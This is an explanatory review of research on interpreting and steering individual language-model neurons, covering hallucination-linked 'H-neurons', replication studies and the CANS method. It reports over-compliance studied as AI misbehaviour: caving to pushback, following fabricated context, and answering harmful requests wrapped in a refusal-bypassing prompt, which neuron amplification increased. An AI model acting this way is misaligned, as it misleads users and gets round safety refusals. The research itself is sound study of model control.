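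The study's largest model is small by current standards, all seven models come from one family, and none of the features was a behaviour like hallucination or toxicity. The study is good evidence that features respond differently to model size, and it gives little reason to expect any particular behaviour to follow the average.

### Describing neurons automatically

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to measure how well a short description captures each neuron. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from text on which the neuron fired. A second model, the simulator, used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, the team published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.

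Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, an overview of such methods, reports that the scores "plummet" as the model under study gets larger. The scores rose slowly when a more capable model wrote the descriptions.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple function, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. A further experiment suggested that the neurons themselves were at least part of the reason for low scores. The team searched for directions in activation space that were easy to describe. Bau Lab notes that in one layer these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This gap exaggerates the difference, because the search selected the directions, but not the neurons, for high scores.

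Tigges and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026 with much better tools and a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents investigated individual neurons by experiment and then wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
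- **Simulation.** The team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- **Synthesis.** From the description alone, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

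The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because random text makes for an easy comparison. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with probes. When the comparison consists of random words, a classifier for politicians can score well by detecting people in general. A harder test of a supposed politician neuron would use passages about judges and generals. The simulation result is more convincing, since a vague description would produce activations in the wrong places and repair little.

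Tigges and colleagues also counted how many functions each neuron has. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected. They then grouped firings with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. But one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. An engineer who switched off that neuron to suppress Colorado might never notice from an ordinary benchmark that this had also damaged the model's handling of tornadoes.

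These findings concern strong activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where the team found that neurons have most of their influence. The study covers one model, so it doesn't show whether larger models have fewer modes per neuron. But it does undermine the older trend, because if better tools can describe most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model, the falling scores of 2023 may have reflected GPT-4's limits as much as the neurons themselves.

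### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues also asked how many neurons the model uses at once. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the experts its router selects for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, the team kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai replied later that month by applying the same budget to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study measured the share of neurons that the model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense families followed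 the same pattern less steeply. The last column below, worked out from the models' nominal sizes, allows for the different ranges that the families cover.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.58× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.49× |
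| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.35× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.18× |

The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters in every family, but the difference varies between families. Part of the increase in neurons may come from the method's 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, which is stricter for better models. It allows a rise of 0.087 if the loss starts at 3, but only 0.058 if it starts at 2, and larger models start lower. The count also covers all layers together, so a deeper model can need more neurons even if the number per layer doesn't rise. inneratom-ai found that extra layers explained most of the increase between two mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family.

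An average can also hide damage concentrated in a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or it could mean that 99% of tokens are unaffected while the loss on the remaining 1% rises by 5.8, which makes the correct token about 330 times less likely. Anyone studying a rare behaviour would need to know which happened.

The low figure of 7.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends partly on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough, which is still a smaller share than the largest Gemma model needs.

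inneratom-ai raised a second doubt, about what makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so specialised. Their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but only if one looks solely at the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the study sorted the same tokens with k-means, a simple algorithm that groups similar items, instead of with the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent specialisation therefore came from the sorting: a neuron that sees only numbers will have numbers among its strongest activations, whatever else it might have responded to. The study did not repeat this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token it is.

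Whether the selectivity comes from the neuron or from the router matters more for interpretation than for control, because in either case zeroing the neuron does no direct damage to tokens that the router sends to other experts. However, further training or an unusual prompt could change the routing, so that the expert receives tokens of a kind it has rarely processed, and zeroing the neuron could then damage those too.

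### What fires a neuron and what it adds

Probes, descriptions and selectivity scores mostly measure what makes a neuron fire, while an intervention changes what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The two can be quite different, because the gate and input vectors set the activation, and the output vector need not match the inputs that make the neuron fire.

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it activates on both password cracking and the Gospels, but its output has a single function. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of when this neuron activates, the kind that much of the earlier research relied on, does not mention "John".

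They interpreted output vectors with the J-lens, which translates a vector into the words it promotes. It does this by estimating how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many pieces of text. They used the J-lens and experiments in which they switched neurons off to estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the J-lens's average, and they describe an improved version.

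The 1% figure covers only what a neuron does at one time, so it does not rule out side effects in other contexts. An engineer who zeroes the "John" neuron to stop a model from recommending password crackers also weakens its answers about the Gospel, even though the neuron never does two things at the same time. The finding makes it easier to predict what an intervention will do at a given moment, but the engineer still has to know every context in which the neuron fires.

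Shone and Dunlap also tested an objection suggested by earlier work, that the same concept looks different from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to find all the neurons that contribute to it. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds in larger models, an engineer could search all 126 layers of Llama 3 405B for neurons with similar output vectors instead of starting again at each layer.

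The evidence supports the other objection, that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it, even though removing the fact means changing many neurons.

### The choice of text

All these numbers depend on the text that researchers fed to the models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work by Tigges and colleagues but asks what was in their collection of prompts and documents. Interpretability is supposed to reveal problems that nobody has anticipated, so the descriptions should also hold on text unlike the text that produced them. The post proposes several kinds:

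- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- gibberish
- "glitch tokens", which are strings that cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and similar documents that developers gave special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also suggests a simple standard: an explanation should help someone predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does.

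Gurnee and colleagues had already found an example in a neuron that fires on "prime factors", which they studied using 300 million tokens of text. In a larger sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who relied on those top examples would have concluded that the neuron responds to German spelling and missed everything else it responds to.

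Jailbreaks matter most on this list for neuron-level control. An engineer who weakens neurons to make a model refuse harmful requests needs the change to work on prompts written to get around refusals, and accuracy on random web text is weak evidence that it will. Gibberish matters less, except when it is used as an attack.

### All predictions and one behaviour

The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons to predict every aspect of the next token nearly as well as before, including grammar, topic, spelling, facts and style. Controlling one behaviour can take far fewer, because it only requires making certain outputs more likely than others.

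Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". A hundred neurons each raise the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.05, for a total of 5. The singular noun "cabinet" lowers it by 3, so "are" wins by 2. Zeroing 41 of the hundred neurons removes 2.05, and the model switches to "is". The model may need thousands of other neurons to rule out "banana" or to continue the story afterwards, but their number doesn't affect this choice. The real number of neurons that control agreement seems to be of this order, since Arora and colleagues found that about 100 are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects.

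The two numbers can also differ in the other direction. A model needs a different set of neurons for each token, and a behaviour like hallucination occurs across many topics. If false statements about medicines depended on 40 neurons and those about court cases on a different 40, covering 50 such topics would take 2,000 neurons. Backup neurons could raise the total further.

The number of neurons behind one behaviour need not grow at the same rate as the number used per token. A larger model may use most of its additional neurons to predict things the smaller model could not predict at all, such as the details of an obscure court case, and still handle verb agreement with about a hundred neurons. It may instead add neurons to every behaviour in proportion. The counts per token are compatible with both possibilities, and distinguishing them requires changing the neurons behind the same behaviour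 in models of several sizes.

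## Hallucination neurons tested from 4 to 70 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment on hallucination. They applied the same procedure to six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models). The procedure finds neurons that contribute unusually strongly when a model gives a wrong answer, then turns those neurons up and down.

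### From trivia answers to a list of neurons

The procedure starts with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Gao and colleagues kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, excluding questions that drew replies such as "I don't know". This filter removes slips and lucky guesses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the answer, because a wrong reply to "Who wrote *Emma*?" is usually wrong only in the name.

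For every neuron and token, they computed a score named CETT, which compares the size of the neuron's contribution with the size of its layer's whole output:

CETT = length of (a × w) / length of the layer's output

Here a is the activation and w is the output vector. In the toy layer from the first section, the three neurons contributed (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1), and the layer's output was (4, 4). Dividing the lengths of the contributions (2, 3 and 2.24) by the length of the output (5.66) gives scores of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.40. The scores add up to more than 1 because the contributions point in different directions. CETT also ignores the sign of the activation, so it can't distinguish a neuron's two poles, even when they have different functions.

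Averaging the scores gives two lists of numbers for each response, one for the answer tokens and one for all the other tokens. A classifier then has to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else. Correct answers are among the negative examples so that the classifier doesn't select neurons that fire whenever the model states a fact, and the remaining words are there to exclude neurons for grammar and phrasing. (The paper's formula for the labels has right and wrong answers the other way round. This looks like a slip, since the text and the published code both treat wrong answers as the positive class.)

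The classifier resembles the sparse probes of the previous section, but a penalty keeps it small instead of a fixed limit of k neurons. Training minimises

prediction error + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

where c₁ to cₙ are the weights on the n neurons. The second term is the L1 penalty. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons in use. The neurons that end up with a positive weight, meaning that a larger contribution makes a wrong answer more likely, are the "H-neurons".

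Gao and colleagues tried several values of λ for each model and kept the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on new responses and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This procedure favours lists of neurons that a model can lose without getting worse at trivia, and it makes the length of the list depend partly on tuning.

### Detection works at both sizes

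The team tested the classifiers on one response per question, with a balance of right and wrong answers. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of responses that each classifier judged correctly, with the baseline in brackets.

| Model | Trivia | Web questions | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
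| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

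The selected neurons beat the random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. On trivia, the classifier did better on the larger model in every family. Results in the other columns are mixed, but the table shows no sign that the signal weakens as models grow.

The method failed only with Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the selected neurons did worse than random ones. That fits poorly with the claim that the neurons detect fabrication in general, although the same method reached 96.7% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Random neurons in Mistral-7B correctly classified 80.9% of the responses about invented entities, so a good deal of the signal must be available almost anywhere in that model.

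### The number of neurons does not follow size

Gao and colleagues report the selected neurons as a share of all neurons. Multiplying by each model's total gives approximate counts.

| Model | Neurons in all | Selected per thousand | Selected neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 0.35 | 161 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 |
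| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 |

The smallest shares are heavily rounded. A share of 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015, which means the method selected between 11 and 34 neurons in the largest Llama. Even so, the trend clearly differs between families. As models get larger, the count rises about sevenfold in Gemma, falls about twelvefold in Mistral and rises modestly in Llama. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have exactly the same number of neurons, but the method selected 161 in Mistral-7B and nine in Llama-3.1-8B. With a difference that large between two models of the same size, six models are too few to show any effect of size.

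The count also changes when other people analyse the same model. The original study found 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B. Nguyen's independent replication, described in the blog post *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, found 38, while *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which used stricter labels and a fixed penalty, found only nine. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original study selected about nine neurons across the whole model. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) trained an L1 classifier on about 21,000 of that model's answers to medical questions and selected 3,046 neurons in a single layer, counting both positive and negative weights.

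A classifier can select more neurons when it has more data or a weaker penalty. The number it selects is therefore a poor measure of how many neurons produce hallucinations, and a rise or fall in that number within a model family is poor evidence about larger models.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To intervene, Gao and colleagues scaled all the selected neurons by the same factor α, between 0 and 3. They point out that a single neuron contributes very little to its layer's output, so its CETT score rises almost exactly in proportion to α. Changing α is therefore a reasonable way to control the neuron's contribution, though the model's behaviour may not change in proportion.

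The team had already used trivia performance with the neurons suppressed to help choose λ, but the main tests of the intervention looked at something else. The hypothesis was that hallucination is one form of *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the model should object, and they tested for other forms of it:

- **False premises.** The question assumes something untrue, for instance that cats have feathers. The model complies if it answers without correcting the assumption.
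- **Misleading context.** The prompt contains fabricated information, and the model complies if it answers from that instead of from what it knows.
- **Pushback.** After the model answers, the user objects: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it swaps a correct answer for a wrong one.
- **Harmful requests.** The team wrapped 390 forbidden questions in a prompt designed to get round refusals. The model complies if GPT-4o judges its response harmful.

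(Less compliance is not always an improvement. A model that summarises a document is usually meant to follow the document, even where it disagrees.)

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests, but not always steadily. As α increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often. The team suspects that strong amplification pushes activations outside the range that the rest of the network can handle.

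Gao and colleagues found that compliance rose with an average slope of about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 increases compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. To reduce over-compliance, however, one can only lower α from 1 to 0. On the same assumption, this switches the neurons off entirely but lowers compliance by only about 3 points on average in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons "proves insufficient for effective control".

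### Robustness or loss of control

Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more robust to interference with a few neurons. This may also make them harder to control, since a model that resists accidental damage to a few neurons will tend to resist deliberate changes to them too.

Changing random neurons would help to explain why changing H-neurons has less effect in larger models. If random changes also have less effect, larger models resist disturbance in general. If only the effect of the H-neurons shrinks, the H-neurons have lost influence. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but report no such baseline for the intervention. Nguyen tested one in Gemma-3-4B, where amplifying the 38 selected neurons made the model follow misleading context 6.3 percentage points more often and amplifying random neurons had no such effect. This is decent evidence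 that the selected neurons matter specifically in one small model, but it doesn't show how a larger model would compare.

The team also altered different amounts of each model, averaging 0.16 neurons per thousand in the smaller models and 0.07 per thousand in the larger ones. Relative to the share of neurons altered, the larger models' behaviour changed more. Relative to the number of neurons altered, which averaged 68 in the smaller models and 92 in the larger ones, the smaller models' behaviour changed more. I would not put much weight on either calculation, because the counts are so arbitrary.

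Three pairs of models provide little evidence about the effect of size. Even if the larger model had the lower slope in all three families, that would happen by chance one time in eight if size had no effect. The models in each pair also differ in more than size, because companies change the training data and methods between models.

One of the four measurements may also be unreliable. The team cut off responses to harmful requests after 256 tokens. Nguyen noticed that models often begin with a disclaimer and become harmful only later, so the cutoff can hide the harmful part. With 256 tokens, amplifying the neurons seemed to raise the number of harmful responses by 6.2 percentage points. With 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. However, the share of responses with highly actionable harmful content rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. If larger models write longer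 disclaimers, the short limit would distort the comparison between sizes.

Nguyen also found that varying α changed the outcome on only 14% of the benchmark's items, so a modest average slope can hide a strong effect on a minority of prompts.

### The neurons predate instruction tuning

Companies first train a model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. To find out which stage produces the H-neurons, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the tuned models to the untuned versions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All six classifiers beat chance on all three sets of questions, and those for both Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on trivia.

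The team also compared each neuron's weights before and after tuning. In most of the models, the H-neurons had changed less than the average neuron. The effect was strongest in Mistral-Small-24B, where they were among the least changed neurons. So the H-neurons seem to come from the original training at both sizes, and instruction tuning changes them little. Tuning could still affect hallucination through other neurons.

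### Why the classifier chooses one neuron over its twin

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* examined how far the list of selected neurons can be trusted by repeating the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again, with AUROCs on Gemma of 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for web questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had at least one close substitute, an unselected neuron whose scores correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more.

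With an L1 penalty, the choice among such neurons is almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have identical scores, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. It can put 2 on either neuron or 1 on each, and the penalty is 2 in every case. If the second neuron's scores are instead 1% higher, a weight of 1.98 on that neuron has the same effect for a smaller penalty, so the first neuron gets a weight of zero. In another sample of questions, the first neuron may have the slightly higher scores, and the list of selected neurons changes.

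An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which encourages the classifier to spread weight across neurons. Putting a total weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while splitting it evenly between two gives 1² + 1² = 2. When the study switched to L2 and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, they included at most a quarter of the original ones. L2 classifiers are also typically 1–3% more accurate, according to the notes that Gao and colleagues published with their code. The short list captures most of the signal, but other neurons also carry it.

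*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* also refitted the L1 classifier on random resamples of the same data and compared the resulting lists of neurons. It measured agreement between two lists by dividing the number of neurons they share by the number that appear in either. Agreement averaged 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. Two lists of ten neurons with an agreement of 0.47 would share six or seven. Agreement was worse across datasets. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared on all three lists. Nguyen saw the same instability in the neuron with the largest weight, which dropped out of the classifier when he loosened the penalty.

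This matters for control because zeroing the listed neurons leaves their substitutes active, as with the neurons that a sparse probe leaves out. Two neurons can also fire together while adding quite different vectors to the residual stream. CETT measures the size of a contribution but not its direction, so the classifier may select a neuron that accompanies wrong answers without helping to cause them.

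The choice of neurons hardly matters for detecting hallucinations when the set is large. Vankadaru and colleagues studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that carefully selected neurons clearly beat random ones only in sets smaller than about 50. With 500 random neurons from the best layer, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, within 0.01 of their best classifier for each model. When they ranked neurons separately at different positions in the text, the top 50 at one position shared at most about three neurons with the top 50 at another, so a fixed list may miss most of the relevant neurons at any token.

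### Switching the neurons off does not make models more accurate

Several teams have tested, mostly on small models, whether removing "hallucination neurons" reduces a model's mistakes. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* zeroed the neurons in its two 4-billion-parameter models. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, did the same in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, searched a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, for neurons behind errors in academic references.

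| Study | Model | Measure | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Gemma 3 4B | Correct trivia answers | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | MedGemma 4B | Correct biomedical answers | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Correct titles | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
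| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Correct authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |

Accuracy fell in both 4-billion-parameter models when the selected neurons were zeroed. The study treats this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because the drops are statistically significant. But its significance test compares the altered model with the unchanged one, not with the random baseline. On trivia, zeroing random neurons accounts for more than half of the drop. On MedGemma, it changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected neurons. The evidence for an effect specific to the selected neurons is therefore weak, and lower accuracy doesn't help anyone trying to reduce errors.

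Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant change in the hallucination rate when they altered the neurons' activations. Zeroing the activations raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them lowered it by 0.06. Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted steering with controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant difference in any of them after correcting for multiple tests. Some of those comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong answers, and the team intervened in only one layer, so they could have missed a small effect.

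The result for Qwen2.5-32B looks much better. Chen and colleagues also selected neurons more carefully. They added a small L2 term to the L1 penalty, which makes the classifier more likely to keep correlated neurons together, and refitted it on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference, out of 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold.

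The evidence for the intervention is less convincing than the evidence for the selection. The title score rose by 6.5 points, but each condition covered about 100 references, so chance alone typically shifts the difference between two title scores by nearly 6 points. Switching off the year and venue neurons made those two fields less accurate. Across the five fields, the advantage over random neurons had a p-value of 0.062. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct authors to zero, which looks more like general damage than control over titles.

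These results can be reconciled with the original study because over-compliance concerns whether a model answers, while accuracy depends on what it knows. Zeroing a few neurons can't supply a missing fact, so at most it can make the model decline a question it doesn't know the answer to, which accuracy scores don't reward. The judge in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* counted refusals as wrong, so replacing a false answer with "I don't know" would have left the score unchanged, and replacing a correct one would have lowered it. Five of the six tasks that Vaddi and Vaddi used ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers, which leaves little room to decline.

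A better test would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Without those counts, the failure to improve accuracy is strong evidence that adjusting these neurons doesn't correct a model's facts, but only weak evidence that it doesn't make the model more cautious. Wu and colleagues, whose method gives each neuron its own scaling factor, argue that using one factor for all the neurons is also part of the problem.

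### Neurons for trivia and neurons for law

Vaddi and Vaddi's main experiment tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of task works on others. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task: trivia, legal rulings, the tone of financial news, school science, moral judgements and vulnerabilities in code. They trained a separate classifier on each task and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others, not far above chance.

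The law and science classifiers did better, working moderately well on each other's questions with scores around 0.7, while the code classifiers were nearly useless on other tasks. A few pairs scored well below 0.5, which means that neurons associated with errors on one task were associated with correct answers on the other. Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing such neurons could increase errors on the second task, but when they tried it, the effect on other tasks was close to zero.

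These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues, whose trivia classifiers worked on biomedical questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* supports their finding, with a trivia classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on web questions. The results probably differ because the trivia, biomedical and web datasets all ask for a short factual answer, while Vaddi and Vaddi changed the type of task along with the topic. In most of their tasks, a "hallucination" is simply a wrong choice, such as labelling a gloomy financial report as neutral. Testing open-ended questions about law and finance would show how much of the drop comes from the topic.

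Model size made no clear difference among these models. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, lost the least AUROC (0.16), and Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, lost the most (0.29). But Mistral-7B lost more than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.25 against 0.20).

### The missing tests on large models

The two studies that examined whether the list of neurons is stable and whether it transfers tested models of at most 4 and 8 billion parameters. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which also detected hallucinations from very small sets of neurons, covered models of 7 to 8 billion and left other sizes to future work. Chen and colleagues went up to 32 billion but tested their neurons in only one model, so their result can't show a trend with model size.

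The choice of H-neurons could be more or less stable in larger models, which have more candidates with similar scores but perhaps also more specialised neurons. Testing this would require little new data, because Gao and colleagues have published sampled trivia answers for Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. Someone with enough computing power could refit the classifiers on resamples of those answers, then compare the H-neurons with the same number of random neurons at each value of α.

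## Changing a neuron's strength without damaging other abilities

Wu and colleagues applied the H-neuron procedure to Llama-3.1-8B, this time selecting neurons using true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This identified 68 neurons. Zeroing them cut the share of false answers from 17.75% to 0.25%, but the model's average score on MMLU, BBH and IFEval also fell, from 73.1% to 55.7%. Halving their strength lowered the average score less, to 68.4%, but left 6.75% of answers false.

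The damage has the same cause as in the first section's toy layer, where one neuron contributed to both insults and grammar. Using one factor for every selected neuron makes the damage worse, because a neuron that contributes only to false answers is changed by the same factor as one that the model also needs for arithmetic. Wu and colleagues' own method, CANS (capability-preserving neuron steering), instead sets each neuron's factor by how much the neuron affects the target behaviour and how much changing it disturbs ordinary text.

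### How much a neuron affects the behaviour

CANS needs a few hundred of the model's own responses with the relevant words marked. For safety, the team used 256 refusals and marked the first words that signal a refusal, such as "not ethical". For toxicity, they marked the offensive words in 500 toxic completions. For hallucination, they marked the answer itself in 133 true responses from Llama-3.1-8B or 108 from Qwen3-4B.

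P measures behaviour as the average log probability of the marked words, given all the text before them. This average rises as the model becomes more likely to write those words. For toxic words, P is the negative of the average, so a higher P is always better.

Each neuron j has a factor αⱼ, which is 1 in the unmodified model. The gradient gⱼ is the slope of P with respect to αⱼ at αⱼ = 1. By the chain rule, gⱼ equals the neuron's activation times the slope of P with respect to that activation, summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. If gⱼ is 0.5, strengthening the neuron by 10% raises P by about 0.05, which makes the marked words about 5% more likely. If gⱼ is negative, weakening the neuron raises P. A single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the slopes of all neurons for one response.

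P is only a proxy for behaviour, but it seems to be a good one when a few words are enough to identify the behaviour. Changes in P accounted for 93% of the variation in safety and 98% in toxicity across a range of test interventions.

### How much a neuron affects everything else

Nobody can test every ability for every neuron, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the model still continues ordinary text in the same way. They took openings from Wikipedia articles, had the unmodified model write four continuations of each, and calculated the slope sⱼ, the rate at which each continuation's log probability changes with each neuron's factor.

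Averaged over continuations, sⱼ is zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so a neuron can make some continuations more likely only by making others less likely. The squares of the slopes don't cancel, and their average is the neuron's Fisher information:

Fⱼ = average of sⱼ²

A neuron whose slope is 2 on half of the continuations and −2 on the other half has a Fisher information of 4. A neuron with slopes of 0.1 and −0.1 has a Fisher information of 0.01, so it affects what the model writes far less.

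This number predicts the KL divergence, which here means the average drop in the log probability of the original model's text once the neurons have changed. With Δⱼ = αⱼ − 1, the prediction for small changes is

KL divergence ≈ ½(F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + … + FₙΔₙ²)

Doubling a change quadruples its cost, and a tiny change costs almost nothing.

The formula ignores interactions between neurons. An exact version would need a term for every pair, and Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 neurons, or 61 billion pairs. Suppose two neurons always do the same thing and each has F = 1. If both are raised by 0.2, the formula predicts a divergence of ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. But together they act like one neuron raised by 0.4, which gives ½ × 0.16 = 0.08. With a hundred such duplicates, the formula would understate the divergence a hundredfold. Many of the H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B had close substitutes, so the problem could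 be serious. However, when Wu and colleagues halved sets of 8,000 neurons, nearly all of the predictions were within 20% of the measured divergence. Effects that cancel probably offset effects that add up, though the team checked this only on small models.

Wikipedia also doesn't cover everything a model can do, so a neuron that the model needs only for Python code would have almost no penalty for being changed. CANS therefore adds a constant λ, equal to the median Fisher information, to every neuron's penalty, so that even a neuron with F = 0 has half the penalty of a typical one. Replacing Wikipedia with instruction-following text gave similar results.

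### Dividing a fixed budget

Write cⱼ = Fⱼ + λ for the damped cost. CANS chooses the changes that maximise the benefit

g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₙΔₙ

while keeping the total cost within a budget ε:

½(c₁Δ₁² + c₂Δ₂² + … + cₙΔₙ²) ≤ ε

At the best solution, the last bit of budget must buy the same benefit whichever neuron it goes to. Otherwise, moving some of it to a better neuron would help. Increasing Δⱼ slightly adds benefit at the rate gⱼ and cost at the rate cⱼΔⱼ, so gⱼ/(cⱼΔⱼ) must be equal for all neurons, and Δⱼ must be proportional to gⱼ/cⱼ. Scaling the changes to use the whole budget gives

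Δⱼ = √(2ε / S) × gⱼ/cⱼ, where S = g₁²/c₁ + g₂²/c₂ + … + gₙ²/cₙ

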